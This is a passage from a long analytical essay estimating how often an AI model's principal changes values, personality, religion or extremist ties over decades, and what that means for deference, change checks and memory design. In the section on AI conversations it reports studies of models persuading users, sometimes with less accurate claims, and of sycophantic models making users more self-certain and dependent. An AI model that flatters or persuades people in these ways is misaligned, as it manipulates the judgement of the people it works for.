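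All of these counts are imperfect. Arrests include innocent people and miss anyone the police never notice. They also depend on the legal definition of terrorism. British arrests rose several-fold in 2025 after the government banned the protest group Palestine Action, and many of those arrested had only held up a sign supporting it. The German category includes people who only advocate violence, but the figure in the table leaves out Islamists. Most recruits are young, so the chance for someone already 30 is probably lower than these estimates, although it could be many times higher in a country sliding into civil war.

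*The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) provides a weak check. Of 706 adults surveyed in Britain, the United States and Western Europe, one (0.1%) reported ever having joined an extremist group. Allowing for chance, the true rate among people like these could be from about 40 to 8,000 per million. The sample came from a paid online panel and wasn't representative, so even that wide range may be wrong.

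### Warning signs are common

Clemmow and colleagues mainly wanted to know how many ordinary people show the supposed warning signs of terrorism. They turned a checklist that researchers had used to describe 125 lone-actor terrorists into survey questions for 2,108 members of the public aged 18 to 50. Only one group of 706 people answered the more sensitive questions directly.

| Reported by members of the public | Share |
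|---|---|
| Diagnosed with a mental disorder | 26.2% |
| Knew of someone else's extremist ideology | 22.6% |
| Had engaged with an extremist group's propaganda | 19.6% |
| Had expressed a desire to hurt others | 12.8% |
| Had interacted with extremists online | 10.9% |
| Had met members of an extremist group face to face | 7.2% |
| Held extremist views | 4.3% |

If an assistant notices the person it works for reading extremist propaganda, that person is doing something about a fifth of this sample admitted to. Most signs linked to extremism were more common among the terrorists than in this sample, but no single sign separated the two groups.

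Members of the public reported an average of 5.3 recent troubles from a list of everyday stresses, compared with 3.2 for the terrorists. This may be because the public described their own lives, while the information on terrorists came from court papers and news reports, and a journalist is unlikely to mention that a friend had recently let a bomber down.

People may also hide sensitive facts, so the researchers tried a method that protects privacy. One group reported only how many statements on a harmless list were true of them. Another group did the same with one sensitive statement added to the list. The difference between the two averages should be the share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true. For online contact with extremists, this method gave an impossible estimate of minus 40%, so the researchers used the direct answers instead. Survey figures for any rare and shameful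 behaviour deserve similar caution.

### Three people who joined and left

Patty Hearst was a 19-year-old newspaper heiress when the Symbionese Liberation Army, a small armed left-wing group, kidnapped her in February 1974. Two months later she announced that she had joined her captors, and within two weeks she helped them rob a bank. The FBI arrested her in September 1975, and she later returned to a conventional life. Her lawyers argued that she had acted under coercion, so it remains unclear how far her beliefs changed.

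Jesse Morton, an American convert to Islam, took longer to turn back. In 2007, at the age of 29, he co-founded the website Revolution Muslim and used it to promote al-Qaeda's ideas. Moroccan police arrested him in 2011, and in prison he turned against the movement and helped the FBI. In 2016, about nine years after co-founding the website, he publicly renounced the cause and joined a research programme on extremism at George Washington University.

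The German lawyer Horst Mahler was 34 when he helped found the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group, in 1970. By 1975 he had broken with it so completely that he chose to stay in prison when kidnappers demanded his release in exchange for a hostage. In 2000 he joined a far-right party, and German courts later jailed him for denying the Holocaust. Anyone studying him in 1990 would have wrongly concluded that he had left extremism for good.

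These people's stories show that radicalization can take anything from weeks to years, and that a person can reverse a commitment more than once. But these people are famous partly because their stories are unusual, so we can't infer from them how long radicalization normally takes.

### Whether people stay out

Researchers distinguish disengagement, which is leaving a violent group, from deradicalization, which is giving up its beliefs. Former members often say they left because they were disillusioned, had family obligations or found a better job. Wintemute and colleagues point out that most of this evidence comes from small interview studies with no comparison group. Members who stayed may have had as many children and job offers. Life events had weak effects in the American panel, which is another reason to doubt that family and work explain why people leave. But few of the panel's respondents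 are likely to have belonged to a violent group, and most were well past the age at which people usually leave one.

The Belgian researcher Thomas Renard examined the records of more than 500 people convicted of jihadist offences in Belgium and concluded in 2020 that fewer than 5% had returned to terrorism. By comparison, American police rearrest about two-thirds of people leaving state prisons within three years of release. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the American figure counts arrests for any crime.

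Mary Beth Altier, Emma Leonard Boyle and John Horgan found much higher rates of return to terrorism when they studied the autobiographies of former terrorists. They counted people who went back to a group as well as those who were convicted again. People who publish memoirs are also an unusual sample, and may have had longer and more eventful careers than most terrorists.

Low reoffending is good evidence that most convicted terrorists don't go back to violence, at least while the authorities are watching them, but much weaker evidence that they have changed their minds for good. Some are too old or too closely watched to act, and others no longer have a group to return to. No one knows how often people give up violent beliefs that they adopted in middle age if they never break the law.

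An assistant therefore has reason to keep a radicalized principal's earlier instructions, even if it stops acting on them. If an assistant working for Hearst had deleted her earlier instructions when she joined her kidnappers, it could not have returned to them 17 months later.

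## What raises or lowers the odds for a particular adult

The rates so far assume we know only a person's age and perhaps their country. Knowing more can change the estimate, though often by less than one might expect. Marriage or a new job barely alters the odds. Therapy may double the chance of a large change in emotional stability, and dementia makes a large change likely. AI systems can shift people's opinions in a single conversation, but the main experiments haven't measured values or followed anyone for more than a few months.

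### Jobs, marriages and other life events

The largest study of life events so far is *Life events and personality trait change* (Haehner, Krämer and colleagues, 2025). They combined seven panels from Australia, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, covering 196,256 people. They compared each person's scores around an event with their own scores at other times, so lasting differences between people who marry and people who don't, for example, can't distort the results. They also subtracted the changes that come with age.

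*Life Events and Personality Change* (Bühler, Orth and colleagues, 2023) had earlier pooled simple before-and-after comparisons from 44 studies. The next table gives the largest statistically clear change, in SDs, that each team found in any Big Five trait. It starts with the events that most people in the seven panels went through.

| Event | People in the seven panels | Haehner and colleagues | Bühler and colleagues |
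|---|---|---|---|
| New job (first job in the older analysis) | 33,363 | Conscientiousness +0.05, year after | Conscientiousness +0.28 |
| Birth of a child | 16,419 | Openness −0.09, year after | Extraversion −0.10 |
| New relationship | 16,369 | Extraversion +0.04, year before | Conscientiousness +0.15 |
| Retirement | 14,685 | None | None |
| Unemployment | 14,379 | Emotional stability −0.06, year before | Emotional stability +0.10 |
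| Graduation | 14,367 | Openness +0.05, year before | Emotional stability +0.16 |
| Marriage | 12,436 | Conscientiousness +0.06, two years before | Openness −0.18 |
| Separation | 9,625 | Agreeableness +0.08, second year after | None |
| Death of a partner | 5,435 | Emotional stability −0.11, year before | None |
| Divorce | 5,153 | Conscientiousness −0.09, year before | Conscientiousness +0.10 |

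In the newer analysis, the average clear effect on a trait was 0.05 SD, and hardly any effect remained more than two years after the event. If true stability is 0.8, the chance that someone changes by more than 1 SD is 11.4% without a shift of 0.05 SD and 11.5% with it. Even the largest effect, a fall of 0.47 SD in life satisfaction in the year after a partner's death, had shrunk to 0.26 SD a year later.

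The two analyses contradict each other on divorce and unemployment, and the timing of their measurements may be the reason. Conscientiousness dips in the year before a divorce. A study that takes its "before" measurement during that dip will record a rise afterwards, even though the person has only returned to normal. Emotional stability could follow the same pattern around the loss of a job.

Another possible reason is that only a third of the studies in the older analysis included people who hadn't had the event. *The crucial role of comparison groups when studying life events*, a published comment on that analysis, warns that before-and-after differences may include changes that would have happened anyway. However, Bühler and colleagues found broadly similar results with and without comparison groups. Both teams agree that people become a little more conscientious after starting work and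 a little less open after marrying.

Migration wasn't among the ten events. The nearest evidence comes from 1,095 German students, 498 of whom spent a semester or two abroad. Those who went abroad already differed from the others before they left. Small differences in how the two groups' openness and neuroticism changed appeared early and seemed to persist five years later, when only 441 students were still responding. Results from students who plan to come home are a poor guide to how personality changes in refugees or in someone who emigrates permanently at 45.

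### Why the average effects are so small

These figures may seem hard to accept, because many people believe that some event changed their personality. The usual explanation is that people react to the same event in opposite ways, and the changes cancel out in the average. For example, one man becomes more sociable after his divorce and another withdraws.

If people often reacted to the same event in opposite ways, their changes would spread out more after the event than they would without it. *Personality development beyond the mean* tested this in 16,368 Germans by comparing people who had experienced an event with their earlier selves and with others who hadn't. Most events had little or no effect on the spread. Only mental health events consistently increased it, and they did so for all five traits. Opposite reactions surely happen, but this result makes it doubtful that they hide large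 effects of marriage or redundancy on most people.

A second explanation is that no single event accounts for much of anyone's life. *Moving Beyond the “Candidate Event Crisis”* followed 4,904 adults every month for two years and estimated the combined effect of 25 events. For most traits, the events together explained 1% to 2% of the differences in how much people changed. For neuroticism and conscientiousness, they explained 8 to 16 times as much together as any one event did alone.

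Even an unusual combination of life events changes the odds of a large personality change very little. Suppose only about one person in 40 has had events that point more strongly towards higher neuroticism than a particular woman's do. If events explain 2% of the differences in change, and true stability is 0.8, her chance of moving more than 1 SD in either direction rises from about 11% to about 12.5%.

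Researchers can't yet predict well whose personality will change most after a life event. *Individual Differences in Event-Related Personality Changes* tested a wide range of personal and social characteristics in eight panels with 90,934 people. Some, including age and life satisfaction, made a repeatable difference to how people changed after an event, but the typical effect was tiny. An assistant that learns the person it works for has married, had a baby or retired therefore has almost no reason to revise its estimate of how much their personality will change. But their circumstances and specific wishes can change quickly, and a new parent may soon want a different will.

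### Therapy

Psychotherapy has a larger effect on traits than any of these events. *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (2017), by Brent Roberts and five colleagues, pooled 207 studies that measured traits before and after treatment, most of it psychotherapy. Traits changed by 0.37 SD on average in about 24 weeks, and emotional stability changed most, by 0.57 SD. Both changes are larger than ordinary maturation typically produces in a decade.

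If true stability is 0.8, the usual formula gives an 11% chance of a shift of more than 1 SD. An average gain of 0.57 SD raises that chance to about 25%, and nearly all of the people who shift that much would become calmer. Few of them would count as a different principal because of this, but someone whose anxiety led them to tell an assistant never to book a flight may well want to withdraw that instruction.

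Most of the change came in the first month of treatment, a speed that surprised Roberts, and there was little more after three months. People with anxiety disorders changed most and people with substance use problems least, while the type of therapy made no clear difference. The evidence on therapy type is weak because the average study had only 91 participants, and Roberts calculates that a study would need about 400 to detect a plausible difference between two therapies.

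The main objection to the claim that therapy changes personality is that people enter therapy when they feel at their worst. A depressed man might rate himself as anxious and withdrawn, then return to his long-standing scores once he recovers. In that case, therapy ended his depression but did not change his traits. Few studies measured both depression and traits often enough to check whether this happened.

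Roberts and colleagues offer three pieces of indirect evidence against this. Treated patients changed more than untreated ones in experiments, healthy volunteers also changed, and the gains lasted well over a year without fading. Each piece of evidence has weaknesses, and Roberts calls the conclusion tentative. For an assistant, the distinction matters mostly for choosing the baseline. If its principal set it up during a severe depression, they may be closer to their lifelong self after treatment than they were when they wrote the instructions.

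### Changing on purpose

Some people who are not ill try to change their personality. In *Changing Personality Traits with the Help of a Digital Personality Change Intervention*, Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues (2021) tested a smartphone coach called PEACH on 1,523 adults for three months. According to a later study, *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention*, users talked twice a day to a chatbot that gave them tasks, feedback and encouragement. About a quarter chose to become less neurotic, a quarter more conscientious and a quarter more extraverted.

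After a coaching program, people who wanted to increase a trait reported a gain of 0.52 SD, and those who wanted to reduce one reported a fall of 0.58 SD. Friends, relatives and partners saw a smaller gain (0.35 SD) and no statistically clear fall. The changes were still there three months after the coaching ended. The comparison group waited only one month before starting the same program, so there was no uncoached group to compare with at the end.

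Other trials have been less encouraging. *A Systematic Review of Volitional Personality Change Research* (2024) pooled seven studies of such programs and found an average change of 0.22 SD in the desired direction, with a margin of error extending almost to zero. For comparison, it estimated that young adults change by about 0.04 SD in three months without trying, and by about 0.14 SD if they want to change but have no program. Much of a program's apparent effect may therefore come from participants' existing wish to change.

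The most serious challenge came from *What explains personality change intervention effects?* (Krämer, Hopwood and colleagues, 2025), which reported three online studies with 2,094 adults. Some participants worked for three months on becoming more like their ideal self, while others practised accepting themselves as they were. Both groups moved closer to their ideals and felt better, but people on the waiting list improved about as much.

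The third study suggested why. An advertisement for a personality change program attracts people who are ready to change and expect to. They may also sense which answers the researchers hope for. These expectations can raise scores even among people who sign up but don't receive the program.

Some newer trials don't rely on questionnaires alone. In *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly* (2025), Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues gave 165 people aged 19 to 78 eight weeks of group training. On questionnaires, participants described themselves as more emotionally stable and more outgoing afterwards. They also took a timed sorting test that measures how readily people associate themselves with words for a trait. It showed a gain in extraversion but not in emotional stability.

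Older adults gained as much as younger ones, perhaps because they did more of the exercises. Most of the gains lasted a year, but only 98 people completed the one-year questionnaire, and the analysis didn't include the untrained group. An even smaller trial, *Improving conscientiousness through a smartphone app and telecoaching intervention*, found a gain of 0.93 SD among people who were coached. Only 44 people finished the trial, including those who weren't coached, so the true effect could easily be half that size.

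A reasonable estimate is that someone who works hard to change a trait might move 0.2 SD further than they otherwise would. If the gain lasted, it would raise the chance of a 1 SD shift from 11% to about 13%. An assistant also has little reason to be suspicious of such a change, because the person wanted it before it happened.

### Dementia and brain injury

Dementia is rare at the ages when most people would set up an assistant. In 2021, Hendriks and colleagues estimated that about 119 per 100,000 adults aged 30 to 64 had it. In old age, it becomes the largest known influence on the odds of change.

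In *Lifetime risk and projected burden of dementia*, Fang and colleagues (2025) used records of about 15,000 Americans followed for up to three decades. They estimated that a 55-year-old has a 42% chance of developing dementia by 95, well above most earlier estimates. The chance was about 4% by age 75 and 20% by 85, so most of the risk comes very late in life.

Dementia usually changes personality. Zhao and colleagues (2016) pooled studies of Alzheimer's disease, the most common form of dementia, and found apathy in 49% of patients and aggression in 40%. Robins Wahlin and Byrne (2011) reviewed studies in which relatives rated patients' current personalities and recalled what they were like before the illness. Conscientiousness fell most, typically by at least two standard deviations, while neuroticism rose and extraversion fell by at least one. Relatives' memories may exaggerate the contrast,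 but these changes are still many times larger than those that follow a divorce.

Suppose we want the odds for a healthy 75-year-old over the next ten years. If about three-quarters of 55-year-olds reach 75 alive and without dementia, roughly 21% of those who do will develop it by 85. Assume that 80% of them move more than 1 SD on conscientiousness at some point, compared with 10% of people who stay well. Then the overall chance is

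0.21 × 0.80 + 0.79 × 0.10 = 0.25

or 25%, two and a half times the figure for healthy people. If only half of the people with dementia changed that much, because many were still at an early stage, the total would be 18%. The 80% and the 50% are guesses. But under either guess, most of the people who change that much, or a little over half of them, have dementia, so a principal's medical history would be more useful than any personality test.

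Changes in self-rated personality may give little warning of dementia. Terracciano and colleagues (2017) examined up to 36 years of self-ratings from 2,046 older Americans. Before the first symptoms, the traits of people who later developed dementia had changed no differently from those of people who did not.

Frontotemporal dementia damages the front and sides of the brain, often between the ages of 45 and 65, and in its behavioural form, personality is the first thing to change. A considerate accountant might start insulting strangers, give money to a swindler and show no interest when his wife falls ill. He may still remember last week perfectly and argue fluently that nothing is wrong. Families are more likely to feel that the patient has become a different person with this disease than with Alzheimer's, as the ratings by patients' relatives showed earlier.

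It is also rare. Coyle-Gilchrist and colleagues (2016) used British data to estimate a lifetime risk of about one in 742 for the whole family of related disorders. But an assistant would be most likely to misjudge this case, because checks of memory and identity would find nothing unusual. If someone aged 55 sharply loses concern for other people, the assistant has a reason to suggest seeing a doctor before it carries out large and irreversible instructions.

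A head injury can suddenly change someone's personality at any age. Norup and Mortensen (2015) applied the Reliable Change Index to relatives' ratings of patients with severe brain injuries and found that 13 of 22 (59%) had changed. The sample was small and did not include people with mild concussion, which is far more common.

### Conversations with AI systems

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. Participants then had three rounds of conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to argue them out of the belief. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and about a quarter of believers no longer leaned towards the theory. The effect hadn't faded two months later.

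This surprised many psychologists, who thought people held such beliefs to meet emotional needs and that facts couldn't change them. The model seems to have had an advantage because it could respond to each person's own evidence. The result is reassuring about conspiracy theories, but the same method might also be able to instill false beliefs.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) later tested how well 19 AI models could persuade nearly 77,000 British adults on 707 political issues. The most persuasive setup moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. After a month, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

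People's views of candidates are harder to change. *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that a model arguing for Kamala Harris in 2024 moved likely Trump voters about four points toward her on a 100-point scale. Similar conversations before elections in Canada and Poland moved opposing voters by about ten points. All these experiments used models less capable than today's, so current systems may be more persuasive.

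A long-lived assistant would have thousands of conversations with one person, and the effect of repetition depends on how much of each conversation's influence lasts beyond the first month. Suppose a monthly conversation with the assistant about some issue shifts the person's opinion three points in one direction, and 40% of that shift remains a month later. If the remainder keeps fading at the same rate, the total effect never exceeds five points. If the remaining 40% is permanent, the effect grows by 1.2 points a month, or about 14 points in a year. A follow-up of one or two months can't distinguish these cases.

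An assistant may also influence people when it isn't trying to persuade them, which persuasion experiments don't test. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025), people discussed a personal quarrel with a model. Those who talked to a flattering version became more convinced they were right and less willing to make up, and they also trusted that version more. An assistant could nudge someone's character this way for years without anyone intending it.

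Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such influence in about 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. They judged that roughly one in 2,100 had severe potential to distort the user's value judgements, for instance because the assistant told someone what to think of their partner. A user who had three conversations a day for 30 years would have about 16 of these on average. That average is probably misleading, because such conversations are likely to cluster among people in crisis. The study also rated only transcripts, so it didn't measure whether anyone's values changed.

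None of these studies gave people a basic values questionnaire before and after, although the tools exist. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed experiments designed to change the values in Schwartz's theory. The closest evidence on character comes from the trial of PEACH, whose chatbot predates today's language models and pushed people only toward changes they had chosen.

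If a principal turns against an old commitment after years of daily conversation with an assistant, the assistant may have helped persuade them, and it now has to decide what the change means. It can't settle whether it influenced them by asking, because someone who has been persuaded well will regard the new opinion as their own. A record of what the assistant argued, and when, would help an outside reviewer more than the assistant's opinion.

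### People's forecasts of their own change

Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson argued in *The End of History Illusion* (2013) that people are poor at predicting how much they will change, so asking someone may be an unreliable way to estimate their odds. The researchers surveyed more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68 about their personality, values (Schwartz's ten) and preferences. Some reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people expected less change than those ten years older remembered.

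In one study, people said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band perform in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform now.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The first is that people may remember more change than occurred, as religious converts seem to. Quoidbach and colleagues checked this against an American panel study and found that remembered personality change was about as large as measured change. But measured change includes measurement error, so memories that match it could still be exaggerated.

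The second weakness is statistical. If true stability is 0.8 and the average doesn't change, the typical person moves about half an SD up or down. Someone who can't tell which should predict no change, because that guess is closest on average. A population of sensible forecasters would therefore seem to have the illusion. To show a real mistake, researchers would need to ask people how *far* they might move in either direction.

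Most replications have found the same gap. Van Ryzin (2016) found it in the work motives of public service professionals, and Haas and Omura (2022) found it was smaller in Japan than in the United States. These studies also compared memories with predictions, so they have the same two weaknesses.

It is better to record people's forecasts and test the same people later. Lachman and colleagues (2008) did this for life satisfaction over about nine years and found that younger adults had overestimated how much theirs would improve. This may not apply to values, because people hope their satisfaction will rise but may not have similar hopes for their values.

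When someone first sets up an assistant, it could get better forecasts from them by asking which of their present commitments they can imagine giving up, what might lead them to do so, and whose instructions it should follow if they did. Asking "Will you still want this in 20 years?" would be less informative because it encourages them to say yes.

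## Estimating how often an assistant's principal would change too much

Someone who sets up an assistant at 45 has roughly a 5% to 27% chance of changing by more than 1 SD on a given basic value by 75. They have about a 3% to 7% chance of ending up with a value ranking that no longer resembles the old one, and a 1% to 6% chance of dropping a religious commitment that one of their instructions was based on. Young adults change more. Nobody has followed people's values for 30 years with a full questionnaire, so these estimates depend heavily on assumptions about what happens after the first 12 years.

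### The inputs

The estimates below are for three imaginary principals, aged 22, 45 and 70 when they set up their assistants. The Dutch values panel is the main source because it covers adults of all ages over the same 12 years. At the start, its Millennials had an average age of 21 and its oldest generation had an average age of 68. A 45-year-old falls about halfway between Generation X (37) and the baby boomers (54).

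| Age at start | True 12-year stability of one value | Rankings with a negative correlation after 12 years | Chance of changing religion, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.53 to 0.75 | 10% | 1.3% to 2% until age 30 |
| 45 | 0.81 to 0.87 | 5% | 0.3% to 0.9% until age 50 |
| 70 | 0.75 to 0.87 | 8% | 0.14% to 0.9% |

The stability figures include the usual correction for measurement error. The range for the 22-year-old is wide because only 106 Millennials stayed in the panel, so their average correlation of 0.34 could easily be off by 0.06. The two ends of the 45-year-old's range come from the two neighbouring generations. The upper end of the 70-year-old's range is the baby boomers' figure, because the oldest people's values may have been just as steady but their answers less reliable.

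Applying the same skewed curve as before to each generation in the study by Leijen and colleagues gives a share of negative correlations of about 10% for Millennials, 7% for Generation X, 3% for baby boomers and 8% for the oldest generation. The averages for Millennials and Generation X didn't differ measurably, so the 22-year-old's true figure may be closer to 7%.

The lower rates of religious switching come from the ages at which Americans told the Pew Research Center they had switched. These imply that about 1.3% of people switch each year from 18 to 29, 0.3% from 30 to 49 and 0.14% after that. The upper rate is the ceiling from the American panel whose members were interviewed twice, doubled for people under 30 because they switch about twice as often as the average adult. As before, the estimates assume that 23% of switches would remove the reason for an instruction.

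### The combined estimates

The Dutch correlations cover either neighbouring surveys or the full 12 years, so the 5-year and 30-year figures need an assumption about timing. Change may build up steadily, with less than half of the 12-year change happening in the first five years and more happening after year 12, or it may level off within a few years. Each range runs from the lower to the higher of the results under these two assumptions.

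For example, the 45-year-old's high figure starts from a 12-year stability of 0.81. If change continues at the same pace, stability after 30 years is 0.81^(30/12), or 0.59, and the usual formula gives a 27% chance of moving more than 1 SD. The low figure starts from 0.87 and is calculated as if no further change occurs after 12 years, which gives 5%. The 22-year-old's high figure is calculated as if change slows to Generation X's pace after the first 12 years.

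An asterisk marks an extrapolation.

| Threshold | Age at start | 5 years | 12 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of more than 1 SD on one given value | 22 | 4–30%* | 16–30% | 16–37%* |
| | 45 | under 1–10%* | 5–10% | 5–27%* |
| | 70 | under 1–16%* | 5–16% | 5–32%* |
| Value ranking no longer resembles the old one | 22 | 2–10%* | 5–10% | 5–15%* |
| | 45 | 1–5%* | 3–5% | 3–7%* |
| | 70 | 2–8%* | 4–8% | 4–10%* |
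| Reversal of a religious commitment behind an instruction | 22 | 1–2%* | 3–4%* | 4–7%* |
| | 45 | 0.3–1%* | 0.6–2%* | 1–6%* |
| | 70 | 0.2–1%* | 0.4–2%* | 1–6%* |

Only six of the 27 cells come from measurements of the same people over the stated period. The religious figures start from real data, but the share of switches that would undo an instruction is partly a guess. The religious figures also describe Americans, while the figures for values describe the Dutch.

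The low figures for rankings are half the estimated share of people who score below zero, because some people score below zero without having changed. Error would put 1% to 2% of unchanged people below zero if it were the same for everyone, and more if many people care about all nine values almost equally. Halving the share is a guess at the combined effect. The high 30-year figures come from lowering the average correlation between old and new rankings by another 0.09 to allow for continued change.

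The estimates for personality traits are similar. For adults of all ages, the American and German panels imply a 3% to 19% chance of moving more than 1 SD on one trait in 12 years, and a 15% to 20% chance in 30 years.

The 70-year-old's figures leave out dementia. The American estimates of dementia risk suggest that roughly 14% of healthy 70-year-olds develop it by 82. If between half and four-fifths of those who develop it change by more than 1 SD, the 12-year range rises from 5–16% to 11–25%. The 30-year figures for this principal are mostly hypothetical, since few of today's 70-year-olds will be instructing an assistant at 100.

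The third threshold also covers non-religious commitments, such as vegetarianism or a political cause, and no one has measured how often people reverse those. The best clue is the American survey question about abortion after rape. At the rate estimated earlier, 1.6% every two years, an instruction that rested on one such opinion would have about a 4% chance of losing its basis after five years, 10% after 12 and 24% after 30. So the religious figures are probably too low for a principal whose instructions rest on several contested opinions.

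### Why the chances can't be added

If each of the 15 traits and values has a 10% chance of moving more than 1 SD, the chances add up to 150%, or an average of 1.5 large shifts per person. The sum isn't the probability that a person has a large shift, since a probability can't exceed 100%. Among 100 people there would be 150 large shifts, but some people would have several and others none.

The share of people with at least one large shift depends on how much the shifts cluster. If shifts on the 15 scales were independent, the share would be 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%. If they always happened together, it would be 10%, and those people would have changed on every scale. The real share falls between the two because large value changes tend to cluster. If the 15 scales behaved like five independent ones, the share would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. No study has measured all 15 scales in the same people for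 long enough to determine which figure is closest.

The same uncertainty applies to the 45-year-old over 30 years. In the next table, the low end of the first row assumes five independent scales with a 5% chance each, and the high end assumes 15 with a 27% chance each.

| What counts as too much change | Chance between 45 and 75 |
|---|---|
| A shift of more than 1 SD on any trait or value | 23–99% |
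| A shift of more than 1 SD on one given value | 5–27% |
| A value ranking that no longer resembles the old one | 3–7% |
| Reversal of a religious commitment behind an instruction | 1–6% |
| Taking part in political violence or joining a violent movement | 0.01–0.2% |

The last row uses the British and German counts for adults of all ages, so it is probably too high for someone already 45. But the choice of threshold affects the estimate far more than any uncertainty about the data does. A developer who designs an assistant to question its principal's identity after any large shift should expect it to do so with at least a quarter of middle-aged principals, and possibly nearly all of them.

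### Most alarms would be false

Suppose a developer builds a check that catches 90% of the principals who have truly crossed a threshold and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. That would be a very good test by the standards of personality questionnaires. If 1% of principals have crossed the threshold, then among 10,000 people:

- 100 have changed, and the check flags 90 of them.
- 9,900 haven't, and the check flags 495 of them.

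Of the 585 alarms, 90 are right, or about 15%. If only 0.1% have crossed the threshold, the check flags nine of the ten people who have changed and about 500 who haven't, so about 2% of its alarms are right. The general formula, with p for the share who have changed, is

share of alarms that are right = 0.9p ÷ [0.9p + 0.05(1 − p)]

The second case is more realistic for an assistant that runs the check every year. In any one year, only about 0.07% to 0.2% of 45-year-olds would reverse a religious commitment that an instruction was based on, so between 1% and 4% of the alarms would be right. A monthly check would be worse, because a principal who never changed could expect about 18 false alarms over 30 years.

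Running the check twice helps if the errors are independent. In the 1% case, about 77% of people who failed both checks would really have changed, although requiring both failures would catch only 81% of the people who had changed. But the errors probably aren't independent, because a man who writes sarcastically about his church, or who is grieving, may fail both checks for the same reason.

The assistant's response to an alarm therefore matters more than the alarm itself. If it stops obeying, it will mostly disobey people who haven't changed. If it asks "You used to want a tenth of your income to go to this mission; do you still?", a false alarm takes only a few seconds of the principal's time, and a correct one may prevent a payment they no longer want to make.

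Rare changes still affect many people when an assistant is popular. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's total at 1.2 billion weekly users. If 0.1% of them had crossed a threshold, that would be 1.2 million people. The check would miss 120,000 of them and wrongly flag about 60 million others. Many users only ask occasional questions, so a change in their values would matter little. But at the same event the company introduced agents that take on ongoing responsibilities, and an outdated instruction to such an agent can do harm without anyone repeating it.

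### Gradual and abrupt change

When change is gradual, people closely resemble who they were a year earlier but may differ greatly from who they were many years earlier. In the eight-panel study by Wright and colleagues, average trait levels moved by only 0.017 SD for extraversion and 0.026 SD for conscientiousness between one year of age and the next, or about 0.002 SD a month. Individuals change faster than averages, but not fast enough for one month's change to be noticeable.

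When change is abrupt, most of it happens within days or months, as it did for Ratisbonne and Patty Hearst, and as it can after a brain injury.

Two imaginary principals, Mara and Tom, both care 1.8 SD more about tradition 30 years after setting up their assistants. Mara's concern for tradition rises by 0.005 SD every month. Tom's stays the same for 20 years, then rises by 1.8 SD within a month of his conversion.

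| The assistant compares | Mara | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| This month with last month | 0.005 SD every time | 0, except for 1.8 SD once |
| Year 10 with the day of set-up | 0.6 SD | 0 |
| Year 25 with the day of set-up | 1.5 SD | 1.8 SD |

An assistant that compares its principal only with how they were a month earlier would never notice that Mara had changed. It could notice Tom's conversion only in the first comparison afterward, because later ones would use the new Tom as the baseline. In Parfit's terms, these monthly comparisons test only continuity. Identity-based deference depends on connectedness, which the assistant can test by comparing the principal with how they were when it was set up.

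The monthly comparison is still useful, because a sudden change more often has a cause the assistant should know about. The principal may have had a stroke, someone may be threatening them, or someone else may be using their account. A sudden change may also reverse, so it makes sense to delay anything hard to undo.

A comparison with the day of set-up can detect both kinds of change, but it can't show when the change happened or why. The result also depends on the person's state that day. If Mara set up her assistant at 22, or during a depression, the assistant would be comparing her with how she was for only a short time.

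Measurement error makes single days a poor basis for either comparison. With questionnaires as unreliable as the Dutch one, two scores from an unchanged person typically differ by about 1.3 SD on the scale used in the table. That is about 250 times Mara's monthly change, and large enough that even Tom's conversion wouldn't count as a reliable change. If the assistant compared yearly averages of 12 monthly scores, the typical difference would shrink to about 0.4 SD, provided the errors were independent. Tom's conversion would then be obvious, and Mara's drift would be detectable after about 12 years.

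An assistant would therefore do best to keep several dated baselines, such as one from the first year and another every few years after that. With these it could tell a principal who changed slowly over 25 years from one who changed last spring. It would need to store them for decades.

### How long today's assistants remember

No consumer chatbot has a record anywhere near that long. CTV News notes that OpenAI released its first consumer product, ChatGPT, in November 2022, so the oldest possible ChatGPT conversation is about four years old. ChatGPT's memory feature dates from April 2024.

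The main developers' documentation from 2026 describes quite different rules for what happens to a user's history.

| Record | How long it lasts by default |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT conversations | Until the user deletes them |
| ChatGPT saved memories | Until the user deletes them |
| ChatGPT memory drawn from past conversations | No fixed period; the system keeps revising it |
| Claude memory | Until the user deletes or resets it; Claude updates it during conversations |
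| Gemini activity | 18 months |

These are the rules for personal accounts. Employers can set their own periods, after which the system deletes old material.

ChatGPT's saved memories began as a list of facts that people asked it to remember. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that these notes became outdated, so the company built a background process, called dreaming, that goes through past conversations and keeps a summary up to date. Once a trip is over, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". OpenAI evaluates whether this memory carries useful facts forward, follows the user's preferences and stays current. These criteria are sensible for recommending restaurants, but the evaluation doesn't test whether the system can recall what a user *used* to want.

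Like a comparison with last month, an up-to-date summary can miss gradual change. If a vegetarian slowly becomes a cattle farmer, a good summary will describe a cattle farmer, and an assistant that relies only on that summary may not realize that an old instruction about animal charities has lost its purpose.

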